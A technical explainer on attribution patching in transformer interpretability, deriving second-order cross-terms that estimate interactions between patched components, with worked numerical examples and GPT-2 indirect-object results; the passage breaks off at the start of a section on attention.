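# Second-order cross-terms as corrections to attribution patching

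## Activation patching and its first-order estimate

Activation patching is an experiment in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The experiment measures how the network's output changes when one internal part takes the value it has on a different input, and it requires one run of the network for every part tested. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate from a single calculation of slopes. Because it treats the network as a linear function of its parts, its estimate for changing two parts together is always the sum of the two separate estimates. Second-order cross-terms, which describe how the effect of one part depends on the state of another, are the lowest-order correction that accounts for interactions.

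### The network

The networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector carried at each token position the residual stream and describes it as a running sum. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in.

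Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and whose outputs are added together. A head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position up to and including that one, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average those positions' value vectors. MLP layers process each position separately. They multiply its vector by a matrix, pass each of the resulting numbers, called neurons, through a nonlinear activation function, and multiply by a second matrix. Normalization rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it and again at the end, where a final matrix produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A logit is a raw score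 that is higher for more probable next tokens.

From here on, a component is any part of the model whose activation (the numbers it produces on a given input) an experimenter can replace. It may be an attention head, a neuron, the output of a whole layer, or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a few active directions out of many. The first-order estimate would be exact for all of these if transformers only added and multiplied by fixed matrices. It is inexact because transformers also apply softmax, activation functions and normalization, and multiply attention weights by values.

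### One prompt, one replacement

The standard worked example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, identifies an indirect object. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, it assigned the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

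The experimenter tracks a single number, the metric, which is usually the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Anything in the model that changes both logits equally cancels out. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend this logit difference over the probability of the right answer, partly because probability can miss components that make the model less likely to give that answer.

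The experimenter also needs a contrasting prompt. Zhang and Nanda make one by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and changes the correct answer from "Mary" to "John". The two prompts have the same grammar, length and setting, so parts of the model that process only those features behave much the same in both. The choice of contrast determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, suggest replacing all the names with three unrelated ones to find every component involved, and making narrower changes to learn what each component represents.

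With the original sentence as the clean prompt, patching one head goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the metric.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but put the saved output in place of the head's own, and let all later layers compute from there.
4. Subtract the clean metric from the patched one.

Head 9 of layer 9 is one of the "name mover" heads that Wang and colleagues identified. It attends mostly to "Mary" on the clean prompt and copies that name towards the output, but on the contrasting prompt it copies "John", so the replacement should lower the metric. Replacing some other heads has the opposite effect. In a variant of the experiment that measures only a head's direct effect on the output, Wang and colleagues found three heads whose replacement sharply lowered the logit difference and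 two whose replacement sharply raised it.

Patching can also go the other way, inserting clean values into the contrasting run. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the two directions are not symmetric, and they illustrate this with a toy circuit in which component C is on only when both of its inputs, A and B, are on. In the clean run, replacing either A or B switches C off, so both appear important. In the contrasting run, restoring only one of them has no effect, because the other still has the wrong value. If A and B contributed independently, reversing the direction would only flip the sign of each effect, so the mismatch indicates that they interact.

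From here on, we start from the clean run and patch in values from the contrasting prompt, as do Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) in *AtP*.

### Gates

Component i has activation a_i on the clean prompt and a′_i on the contrasting prompt. The patch direction is the difference, δ_i = a′_i − a_i. Each component has a gate t_i, a number from 0 to 1, and we add t_i δ_i to its activation while the model runs on the clean prompt. F(t) is the metric as a function of all the gates. This notation follows *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026).

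With every gate at 0 the model is untouched, so F(0) is the clean run. Let v_i stand for the setting in which gate i is 1 and all others are 0. The patching effect of component i is then

Δ_i = F(v_i) − F(0).

Only settings made of zeros and ones correspond to actual patching experiments. F is also well defined at intermediate settings, such as one that puts a head's output 30% of the way from one value to the other, even if no prompt produces that output. These intermediate settings give F a slope.

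Adding t_i δ_i to component i's activation is a shift patch. When only component i is patched, nothing upstream of it has changed, so a full shift (t_i = 1) sets the activation to exactly a′_i, just as overwriting it would. The two procedures can give different results when an earlier component is also patched.

In the Mary-and-John example, many of the patch directions are zero. The prompts are identical up to the second name, and each activation in a model like GPT-2 depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so every activation at the first nine of the 14 tokens is the same in both runs. With 144 heads at each of the remaining five positions, a patch could alter 720 head outputs.

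### From slopes to an estimate

The gradient of a function with many inputs is the list of its slopes, one for each input. An entry gives the rate at which the output changes when that input moves slightly and the others stay put. A first-order Taylor expansion uses the gradient to replace the function, near some starting point, with a flat approximation. At the clean run it reads

F(t) ≈ F(0) + t_1 ∂_1F(0) + t_2 ∂_2F(0) + … + t_N ∂_NF(0),

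where N is the number of components and ∂_iF(0) is the slope in gate i. Setting gate i to 1 and the rest to 0 leaves one term, the attribution-patching estimate:

Δ_i ≈ g_i = ∂_iF(0).

Opening the gate moves the activation along δ_i, so by the chain rule, the metric's slope in the gate is the dot product of δ_i and the metric's gradient with respect to the activation. The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Suppose a head's output has two entries, (2, 0) on the clean prompt and (0, 1) on the contrasting one, and the gradient on the clean prompt is (0.5, −0.3). Then δ_i is (−2, 1), and the estimate is (−2)(0.5) + (1)(−0.3) = −1.3.

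Nanda introduced and named the method in *Attribution Patching*, a 2023 write-up of a project begun at Anthropic. Nanda uses the same formula but reverses the convention above, patching clean values into the corrupted run and taking the gradient there. Changing the sign therefore does not convert estimates from one convention to the other. Kramár and colleagues also credit Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017) with the first-order expansion.

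The first-order estimate is appealing because it takes little compute. Backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies gradients when a network is trained, starts from a single output number and works backwards through the layers. At each operation, it combines the slopes already found for later activations with the local slope of that operation. It passes through all the later layers to reach the early ones, so one backward pass yields the gradient at every head and every neuron. The full calculation takes two forward passes, one per prompt, one backward pass, and a dot product for each component.

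Exact patching measures one component per run, so N components need N patched forward passes in addition to the two ordinary runs. In Nanda's example, GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, since a backward pass takes roughly twice the work of a forward one. It therefore reduces the compute by a factor of about 30,000. Models have far more neurons than heads. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

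*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) applies the same linear approximation to the connections between components, again with two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda presents attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, with exact patches to check the most promising candidates. On the indirect-object task, he found that it approximated exact patching well for head outputs but badly for the whole residual stream, where the patch is large relative to the original activation.

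### What the straight line leaves out

Describing the error requires the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope in gate i changes as gate j opens. The diagonal entries, where i = j, measure how a component's own slope changes along its patch, and the off-diagonal entries measure how opening one gate changes the slope in another.

The remainder is whatever a Taylor estimate still misses after the terms that it keeps. For a single component, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the error of the first-order estimate into half the second derivative along the patch and a leftover of third order. In gate notation,

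Δ_i = g_i + ½ G_ii + remainder,

where G_ii is the self-curvature, the second derivative of F in gate i alone. For a smooth metric and a small enough patch, halving the patch cuts the error of the first-order estimate to about a quarter, and the remainder after the curvature term to about an eighth. Real patches have a fixed size, though, and nothing guarantees that it is small.

Curvature can make the first-order estimate badly wrong even when only one component is patched, as happens in attention. If only one key changes, its attention weight is an S-shaped function of its score. Suppose the clean score is −6, giving a weight of about 0.002, and the patch raises the score by 8, taking the weight to 0.88. The curve is almost flat at the clean score, so the first-order estimate of the rise is only 0.02.

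Interaction needs two. The interaction between components i and j is the effect of patching both, minus the sum of their separate effects:

I_ij = [F(v_i + v_j) − F(0)] − Δ_i − Δ_j.

When the first-order expansion replaces F, the joint effect becomes g_i + g_j and the separate effects become g_i and g_j, so the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects is zero. This result doesn't depend on the model, the prompt or the components, so attribution patching predicts zero interaction for every pair. Nanda acknowledged that the method "will neglect any interaction terms" and treated curvature as a separate problem.

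Three small functions of two gates show that the problems really are separate.

| F(t) | Each separate effect | Estimate of each | True joint effect | Estimated joint effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − t_1)² + (1 − t_2)² | −1 | −2 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| (1 − t_1)(1 − t_2) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| 1 − t_1 t_2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The sum of squares has curvature but no interaction. Both single estimates are wrong by a factor of two, but the true effects add exactly. The product (1 − t_1)(1 − t_2) behaves like Heimersheim and Nanda's circuit in which A and B must both be on. Its single estimates are exact, but its joint estimate is off by the full size of the effect. In 1 − t_1 t_2, either component is enough on its own, so the output changes only when both are patched. GPT-2 small has something close to this last case, since Wang and colleagues found backup heads that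 take over copying the name only when the regular name movers are knocked out.

The single-component estimates in the last two rows are already perfect, so improving them would not help. Even with exact activation patching, adding up the effects of individual components gives the wrong joint effect. Measuring interactions directly requires patching pairs, and the 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, each needing a separate forward pass on every prompt. In the Taylor expansion, interactions first appear in the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. Zhang and Wang point out that joint patches involve these entries, but omit them from their correction because ranking components one by one does not require them.

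## The mixed second-order term for a pair of components

### Four runs

Measuring the interaction between components i and j takes four runs of the model: the clean run, one with i patched, one with j patched, and one with both. Let F(1,0) be the metric when gate i is at 1 and gate j at 0, with every other gate at 0. Writing out the separate effects in the definition of the interaction gives

I_ij = F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0).

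The interaction can also be written as [F(1,1) − F(1,0)] − [F(0,1) − F(0,0)]. The first bracket is the effect of patching j when i is already patched, and the second is the effect of patching j alone. The interaction is therefore how much j's effect changes once i is patched. Swapping i and j leaves the formula unchanged, so it is also how much i's effect changes once j is patched.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured how patching one attention head changes the effect of patching another in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Head 7 of layer 10 pushes the model towards the wrong name, so patching it alone raises the logit difference by 1.25. When head 6 of layer 8 is already patched, patching head 7 of layer 10 raises the logit difference by only 0.62, so the interaction is −0.63. The paper counts a fall in the metric as a positive effect,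 so the interactions it reports have the opposite sign. It uses overwrite patches, but the four-run formula is the same.

The sign of an interaction means little without the signs of the separate effects. If both effects are positive, a negative interaction means that patching both components raises the metric by less than the sum of their separate effects. If both are negative, as for two heads that help the model answer correctly, it means that patching both lowers the metric by more than the sum.

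A small function makes it possible to check every quantity in this section by hand. Suppose two components feed a tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out towards −1 and 1:

F(t) = tanh(0.5 + 0.3 t_1 + 0.4 t_2).

| Run | Gates (t_1, t_2) | F |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 0) | 0.46212 |
| Component 1 patched | (1, 0) | 0.66404 |
| Component 2 patched | (0, 1) | 0.71630 |
| Both patched | (1, 1) | 0.83365 |

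The separate effects are 0.2019 and 0.2542, which add up to 0.4561. The joint effect is 0.3715, so the interaction is −0.0846. Each patch moves the tanh towards its flat region, where the other patch has less effect.

### The expansion to second order

The second-order Taylor expansion extends the first-order one with half of every Hessian entry, multiplied by the two gates it belongs to:

F(t) ≈ F(0) + Σ_i g_i t_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j G_ij t_i t_j.

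With gates i and j at 1 and all others at 0, four Hessian entries remain: G_ii, G_jj, G_ij and G_ji. For a smooth function the order of differentiation makes no difference, so G_ij = G_ji. The double sum includes the pair twice and each self-curvature once, which leaves

F(1,1) − F(0,0) ≈ g_i + g_j + ½G_ii + ½G_jj + G_ij.

We can also see why the coefficients differ by opening gate j and then gate i. As gate i opens, its own curvature shifts the slope in gate i by an amount that grows from zero to G_ii, so the average shift is half of G_ii. Gate j is already fully open, so it shifts that slope by G_ij throughout i's patch.

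The second-order estimates of the separate effects are g_i + ½G_ii and g_j + ½G_jj. Subtracting them from the joint estimate leaves only the cross-term:

I_ij ≈ G_ij.

In the tanh example, each correction brings the estimate closer to the true joint effect of 0.3715.

| Terms in the estimate | Estimated joint effect |
|---|---|
| g_1 + g_2 | 0.5505 |
| with ½G_11 and ½G_22 | 0.4597 |
| with G_12 as well | 0.3724 |

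The self-curvature terms remove about half of the first-order error, and the cross-term, −0.0872, removes nearly all the rest. The two single-component estimates are too high by 0.0013 and 0.0022, while the cross-term is too low by 0.0027. These errors largely cancel, so the last estimate is more accurate than its parts.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) makes the same split for a network's input features, such as the pixels of an image. It separates the Hessian into a diagonal matrix, which describes each feature's isolated second-order effect, and an off-diagonal matrix, which describes interactions. An interaction term belongs to two features, so a method that gives each feature a single score has to divide it, and Deng and colleagues require the two shares to add up to the whole term. Integrated Gradients, which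 averages the gradient along a straight line between two inputs, gives each feature half. Multiplying the gradient by the input, the counterpart of attribution patching for input features, leaves the interaction term out.

Splitting the cross-term between the two components makes the estimates for single patches less accurate, though. Adding half of −0.0872 to the second-order estimate for component 1 would lower it from 0.2032 to 0.1596. The two components' scores would then sum to the estimated joint effect, but the actual effect of patching only component 1 is 0.2019, which is much closer to the original estimate. Scores for single patches should therefore exclude cross-terms, which should be kept as separate quantities for estimating joint patches.

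### Vector activations

Most components produce a vector, so the metric has many second derivatives for each pair. Let H_ij be the matrix with one row for each entry of component i's activation and one column for each entry of component j's, holding the metric's second derivatives in those two entries. Opening the gates moves the activations along δ_i and δ_j, so applying the chain rule twice gives

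G_ij = δ_iᵀ H_ij δ_j.

The product H_ij δ_j is the rate at which the metric's gradient at component i changes as gate j opens. The dot product with δ_i keeps only the part of that change along i's patch. If δ_i = (−2, 1), as in the earlier worked estimate, δ_j = (1, 3), and the rows of H_ij are (0.1, 0) and (0.2, −0.1), then H_ij δ_j = (0.1, −0.1) and G_ij = (−2)(0.1) + (1)(−0.1) = −0.3.

A cross-term can be zero even when H_ij is not, because the gradient may change only in directions orthogonal to δ_i. The cross-term is therefore specific to the two replacements, and a different contrasting prompt usually changes it by changing the patch directions. It also scales with the product of the two patch sizes, so halving one patch halves it and halving both divides it by four.

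Researchers used mixed derivatives to detect interactions before Nanda introduced attribution patching. In *Explaining Local, Global, and Higher-Order Interactions in Deep Learning*, Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2021) computed these derivatives for pairs and larger groups of input features, and reported that this method detected interactions better than a technique based on the network's weights.

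### The average over the unit square

The cross-term is the mixed derivative at one setting of the gates, the clean run. The true interaction is the average of the same derivative over all settings of the two gates between 0 and 1. To prove this, let s be the value of gate i and u the value of gate j, and integrate the mixed derivative over s first. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

∫₀¹ ∂_i∂_jF(s,u) ds = ∂_jF(1,u) − ∂_jF(0,u).

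Integrating the right-hand side over u gives

[F(1,1) − F(1,0)] − [F(0,1) − F(0,0)] = I_ij.

The settings (s, u) fill a square of area 1, so the double integral is also the average:

I_ij = average of ∂_i∂_jF over the unit square.

The second-order estimate replaces this average with the value at the clean corner, (0,0). In the tanh example, the mixed derivative is −0.0872 at the clean corner, −0.0891 with only component 1 patched, −0.0837 with only component 2 patched, and −0.0610 with both patched. Its average over the square is −0.0846, which is the interaction.

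Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a version of this identity for one component and its bypass, meaning everything that reaches the later layers without passing through the component. If δ_M and δ_B are the changes in the component and the bypass between the two prompts, their interaction is δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B, where H̄ is the Hessian averaged over the parallelogram that the four runs span. The size of the interaction is at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the largest curvature anywhere in the parallelogram. The curvature at the clean run alone is not enough to bound the interaction. A similar bound applies to two components.

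They also moved the patched activation of six GPT-2 heads gradually from its clean to its contrasting value, and found that each head's interaction with its bypass grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The growth would be exactly proportional if the mixed derivative were constant, so the result suggests that the average curvature for these six heads did not change much as the patch grew.

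If the metric is a function of one gate plus a function of the other, the mixed derivative is zero everywhere on the square, so the interaction is zero at any patch size. Transformers that the Tracr compiler builds from short programs often nearly have this additive form, because Tracr stores each program variable in its own directions of the residual stream. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 such programs, and in 99 of them every interaction between a component and its bypass was below 0.00001.

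A zero cross-term is weaker evidence, because the components can still interact. For F(t) = t_1² t_2, the mixed derivative is 2t_1, which is zero at the clean run, but the interaction is 1. Functions with kinks are a more serious problem. The function max(0, t_1 + t_2 − 1) is 0 in the first three runs and 1 in the fourth, so its interaction is also 1. Its second derivatives are zero everywhere except along the line t_1 + t_2 = 1, where they don't exist. The proof assumes that slopes change smoothly, so it fails for networks built from ReLUs, activation functions that output zero for negative inputs and return positive inputs unchanged. Deng and colleagues note the same limitation and analyse a smooth approximation of the ReLU instead.

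### The leading error

How far the corner value is from the average depends on how the mixed derivative changes across the square. Near the clean run it is approximately

∂_i∂_jF(s,u) ≈ G_ij + s F_iij + u F_ijj,

where F_iij is the third derivative taken twice in gate i and once in gate j, and F_ijj is taken once in i and twice in j. Both are values at the clean run. The averages of s and u over the square are ½, so

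I_ij − G_ij ≈ ½(F_iij + F_ijj).

This leading error shrinks faster than the cross-term as the patches get smaller. Scaling both patches to a tenth of their size divides the cross-term by 100 and the leading error by 1,000.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, give the coefficient of a Taylor term with k derivatives in one gate and m in another as 1/(k! m!), which is 1 for the cross-term and ½ for each of the two mixed third-order terms. They also prove that the terms involving every variable in a given set, and no others, add up to the set's Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that measures what a group produces beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups. For two components, this is the four-run interaction. The cross-term is therefore the first term in a series that adds up to the true interaction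 if the series converges.

In the tanh example, the leading error alone is misleading. The table below gives the interaction and the cross-term with both patches at full size, half size and a tenth of full size.

| Size of both patches | I_12 | G_12 | I_12 − G_12 | ½(F_112 + F_122) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | −0.08456 | −0.08722 | +0.00266 | −0.02374 |
| Half | −0.022851 | −0.021806 | −0.001045 | −0.002967 |
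| One tenth | −0.0008926 | −0.0008722 | −0.0000204 | −0.0000237 |

For patches a tenth of the size, the leading error term is close to the actual error. At full size it has the wrong sign and is about nine times too large, because terms of fourth and higher order more than cancel it. Starting from the clean run, the mixed derivative first becomes more negative, reaching about −0.092, and then weakens towards −0.061 at the far corner. These departures from its clean-run value happen to balance, which makes the cross-term's relative error smaller for the full patches (3.1%) than for the half-size ones (4.6%). The close agreement at full size is therefore partly luck and may not hold for larger patches.

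### A change in another component's score

The cross-term can also be interpreted without a joint patch. Component j's attribution score g_j is the metric's slope with respect to gate j. Differentiating g_j with respect to gate i gives G_ij, so the cross-term is the rate at which j's attribution score changes as we begin to patch i.

Patching component 1 fully and recomputing the score of component 2 shows this change directly. In the tanh example, the score falls from 0.3146 to 0.2236, a change of −0.0910. The exact patching effect of component 2 falls from 0.2542 to 0.1696, and this change of −0.0846 is the interaction. The cross-term predicts a change of −0.0872 in both cases, using only derivatives at the clean run. The three numbers differ because recomputing the score averages the mixed derivative along one edge of the unit square, exact patching averages it over the whole square, and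 the cross-term uses its value at the clean-run corner.

An interaction can be large enough to reverse the sign of an effect, as Vaidvanathan and colleagues found with head 2 of layer 11, one of the backup heads. Patching it in the intact model raises the logit difference by 0.36, so the head is harmful there. Once the name mover heads are patched as a group, patching the same head lowers the logit difference by 0.24. The interaction between the head and the group is therefore −0.60, larger in magnitude than either effect.

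A component can also have an attribution score of zero but a large cross-term, as both components do in the earlier function 1 − t_1 t_2. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports a similar pattern among ten heads of GPT-2 on the indirect-object task. It maps all 45 pairs by their synergy (the joint effect of components that work together) minus their redundancy (the overlap between components that can replace each other). Three heads with almost no effect when ablated alone, including head 9 of layer 9, had substantial effects in pairs. Computing cross-terms only among the components with the highest attribution scores could therefore miss important pairs.

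### Sets of components

The expansion extends directly to a set S in which every component is patched:

joint effect of S ≈ Σ g_i + ½ Σ G_ii + Σ G_ij,

where the first two sums run over the components in S and the last over its pairs. A set of k components has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 components have 45 and 100 have 4,950. The cross-terms multiply much faster than the other terms, and if most of them have the same sign, their sum can be large even when each is negligible.

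Suppose 100 components contribute equally to the tanh's combined input of 0.7, so that each adds 0.007. Patching all of them still has a joint effect of 0.3715, and the first-order estimates still add up to 0.5505. Each component has an attribution score of about 0.0055 and a cross-term of −0.000036 with each of the others. The 100 self-curvature corrections add up to −0.0018, but the 4,950 cross-terms add up to −0.1763 because they are all negative. If their signs were random, they would typically add up to only about 0.0025 in either direction.

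Dividing a model into finer components can thus make attribution patching look nearly perfect on single patches while barely reducing the joint error. In the 100-component example, the sum of the separate effects would still be too high by about 0.177 even if each effect were measured exactly.

Whether a real model's cross-terms share a sign has to be measured. Zhang and colleagues have related evidence for single components. They averaged each attention head's attribution-patching error over many prompts, then summed these averages over all heads. The sum was 81% to 96% as large as it would have been if every average had had the same sign. These errors come from self-curvature and higher-order terms in one gate, so they don't show that cross-terms share a sign.

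The indirect-object circuit shows how much separate effects can miss. It contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Over 1,000 pairs of prompts, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that overwriting the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Overwriting the circuit lowers it by about 4.8, but overwriting all 144 heads lowers it by 3.68. The interaction between the two groups is +2.52, so once the circuit is overwritten, overwriting the remaining heads raises the logit difference by 1.08.

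At second order, the interaction between two groups of components is the sum of the cross-terms for all pairs with one component in each group. The circuit and the remaining heads form 3,068 such pairs. If these cross-terms accounted for the entire interaction, they would average about 0.0008 each, too small to stand out in a measurement of any single pair.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the exact joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects plus one interaction for every subset of two or more components, so pairs need not account for all of the interaction. Ten components have 1,013 of these subsets, and only 45 are pairs. The second-order expansion has no term for three components at once. For example, if F(t) = t_1 t_2 t_3, every attribution score, self-curvature and cross-term is zero at the clean run, yet patching all three components changes the metric by 1.

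An experimenter can check the total without measuring each pair, by patching the whole set once and comparing the result with the sum of the separate effects. A difference shows that the set contains interactions, but not where they are. If there is no difference, positive and negative interactions may still have cancelled, as MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris point out in a post that proposes a different definition of interaction.

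### One baseline or an average

So far, every component outside the pair has kept its clean activation, and the replacements have come from one contrasting prompt. The four-run interaction depends on both choices. Using a different one of the four runs as the starting point can change the interaction's sign but not its size. Exchanging "patched" and "unpatched" for one component reverses the sign, and exchanging them for both leaves the interaction unchanged. The size of the cross-term, however, varies with the starting point. In the tanh example, the cross-term is −0.0872 at the clean run and −0.0610 at the run with both components patched.

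The effect of patching a single component also depends on the starting point. Patching component 1 in the clean run changes the metric by 0.2019, while restoring it when both components are patched changes the metric by −0.1174. The difference in size between these two changes is the interaction. This explains a general result of Deng and colleagues about occlusion, which removes one feature at a time from a complete input. If the expansion starts from an input with every feature absent, a feature's occlusion score includes the whole of every interaction involving that feature.

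The alternative is to average over many backgrounds. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, define interactions relative to a reference distribution, such as a collection of prompts. Suppose that the replacements for components i and j come from two prompts drawn independently. The interaction is then

F(clean, clean) − E[F(clean, random)] − E[F(random, clean)] + E[F(random, random)],

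where the first entry describes component i, the second describes component j, and E is the average over the draws. This is the average of the four-run interaction over the possible replacements. If the activations of i and j vary together across the prompts, the definition also subtracts what MacLeod and colleagues call the generalized covariance: the average metric when both replacements come from the same prompt, minus the average when they come from different ones.

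The product F = xy shows the difference. With a single contrasting input (x′, y′), the interaction is (x − x′)(y − y′). The averaged definition replaces x′ and y′ with the means of x and y, then subtracts their covariance. If x and y usually rise and fall together, this subtraction makes the interaction smaller for an input where both are unusually high.

The two definitions also differ in scale, so their values are not directly comparable. Suppose the reference distribution for the tanh example patches each component independently with probability 1/2. The averaged interaction at the clean run is then −0.0211, a quarter of the four-run value, because only a quarter of the draws patch both components.

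With more than two components, the averaged definition also averages over the states of the others. In F(t) = t_1 t_2 t_3, the four-run interaction between components 1 and 2 is 0 when component 3 is clean and 1 when it is patched. Averaging over the two states of component 3 gives ½, so the pair receives part of a three-way interaction that is left out when component 3 is kept clean. Averaging can also give zero for a pair that does interact, if the interaction is positive for some states of the other components and negative for others.

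Averaged terms are useful for studying how two components usually interact across a dataset, but less useful for correcting attribution patching, which predicts how a particular patch changes a particular clean run. They add up to the metric's difference from its mean over the reference distribution, rather than from its value on the clean run as the single-baseline terms do. Estimating an averaged interaction with cross-terms would also require derivatives at many backgrounds, because a Hessian at the clean run gives the curvature only at that point.

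## Where interactions come from in a transformer

Two components interact when a nonlinear operation combines their signals. They can also appear to interact in a purely linear network if one feeds the other, because the result then depends on how patching both is defined.

### Shift and overwrite patches

Consider a chain in which component i passes its activation to component j, and j passes its own to the output. Every weight is 1, and both activations are 0 on the clean prompt and 1 on the contrasting prompt. Patching either component alone raises the output from 0 to 1.

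With shift patches on both, i sends 1 to j and the second patch adds another 1, so the output is 2. In general F(t) = t_i + t_j, and the interaction is 0. With overwrite patches, j takes the value 1 whatever i sends it, so the output is only 1. At intermediate settings, gate j moves the activation a fraction t_j of the way from its current value, t_i, to its contrasting value, 1:

F(t) = t_i + t_j(1 − t_i) = t_i + t_j − t_i t_j.

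The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and so is the cross-term, although nothing in the network is nonlinear.

Researchers use both definitions. Zhang and colleagues add the shifts and recompute the later layers, while Kramár and colleagues overwrite every component in a set with its value from the other prompt. Adding both shifts can give j a value it has on neither prompt, such as the 2 in the chain. Overwriting gives j its value from the other prompt, but prevents i from affecting it.

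The two cross-terms differ by a simple amount in any network. Let c(t_i) be the change that i's patch causes in j's activation while gate j is closed. With both gates open to some degree, j's activation is

shift: a_j + c(t_i) + t_j δ_j

overwrite: a_j + c(t_i) + t_j [δ_j − c(t_i)].

At t_j = 0, the slope in gate j is the metric's gradient at j, dotted with whatever multiplies t_j. Overwriting therefore lowers this slope by the dot product of the gradient and c(t_i). On the clean run c is zero, and it grows at the rate c′(0) as gate i begins to open, so

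G_ij (overwrite) = G_ij (shift) − ∇_jM · c′(0),

where ∇_jM is the metric's gradient at component j on the clean run. The last term is the first-order effect that i has through j. In the chain it is 1, which gives 0 − 1 = −1.

This term depends on δ_i but not on δ_j. Overwriting j with its own clean value has no effect by itself, but it still blocks any effect of i that passes through j. The earlier rule that halving either patch halves the cross-term holds only for shift patches.

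Overwriting can also make a chain look like a pair of substitutes. The function t_i + t_j − t_i t_j is a logical OR, which equals 1 if either gate is open. Four measurements with overwrite patches are therefore not enough to tell whether two components do the same job or one works through the other. The interaction of −0.63 between head 6 of layer 8 and head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small came from overwrite patches, so part of it may be the earlier head's effect through the later one.

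The same ambiguity affects estimates from random subsets. Kramár and colleagues study an estimator that patches each component with probability p, then compares the average effect of subsets that contain a given component with the average effect of subsets that don't. They show that if only pairs interact, the estimate is off by p times the sum of that component's interactions with all other components. With p = 0.1, the estimate for i in our chain is 0.9 instead of 1, because one subset in ten overwrites j and blocks i.

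The two definitions agree when neither component in the pair can affect the other. This is true of two heads in the same layer. It is also true when the component in the later layer is at an earlier token position, because it cannot receive anything from later tokens. From here on, G_ij is the shift cross-term unless noted otherwise.

### Edge scores are not cross-terms

Edge attribution patching also gives a number to a pair of components, but that number estimates the effect of patching the edge between them, not their interaction. An edge is a connection through which one component's output enters another's input. Patching the edge from i to j gives j the contrasting version of i's output, while everything else that receives i's output still gets the clean version. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues,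 2025) gives the first-order estimate of this effect as the dot product of i's change in activation with the metric's gradient at j's input. The paper denotes this score by I_ij, the symbol used here for an interaction.

An edge score is first-order because it contains one gradient and one patch direction. In the chain, the edge from i to j has a score of 1, while the shift cross-term is 0 and the overwrite cross-term is −1. The scores of all edges leaving i, including the edge to the output, sum to i's attribution score g_i. Edge scores therefore show where a component's first-order effect goes, but they cannot correct it.

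Either quantity can be zero when the other is not. Two heads in the same layer have no edge between them, but their cross-term may be large. Components joined by a strong edge may have no shift cross-term. If the direct edge is the only route from i to j, its score equals the effect that the overwrite rule subtracts. Otherwise, the rule also subtracts i's effects on j through other components.

### Where two patches meet

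Shift cross-terms come only from nonlinear operations, and the chain rule gives each operation's contribution. Component j's attribution score is a sum over the paths from j to the metric, and each path contributes a product of the slopes of its operations. Opening gate i changes those slopes only where it changes the input of a curved operation. Collecting the changes gives

G_ij = Σ_o λ_o · o″[x_i, x_j],

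where the sum runs over the network's operations o. Here x_i and x_j are the rates at which the operation's input changes as gates i and j open, o″[x_i, x_j] is the operation's own second derivative along those two directions, and λ_o is the metric's gradient at its output. The earlier tanh example has a single operation, so its cross-term has a single contribution.

An operation contributes to the cross-term only if both patches change its input, its mixed second derivative along the two resulting directions is nonzero, and its output affects the metric. Residual additions and multiplications by fixed matrices are linear, so they contribute nothing directly, but they determine which later operations the patches affect.

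Two heads in the same layer read the same residual stream and write to it in parallel, so they can interact only through operations downstream of both. For two heads in the last layer of GPT-2 small, those operations are the final MLP layer, the normalization steps before and after it, and the metric. Two heads in an early layer can interact through every later layer. If one component is upstream of the other, the operations between them contribute nothing to the shift cross-term, because only the upstream patch reaches them.

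### Attention

An attention head contains two products of quantities that depend on the prompt: query times key, and attention weight times value.

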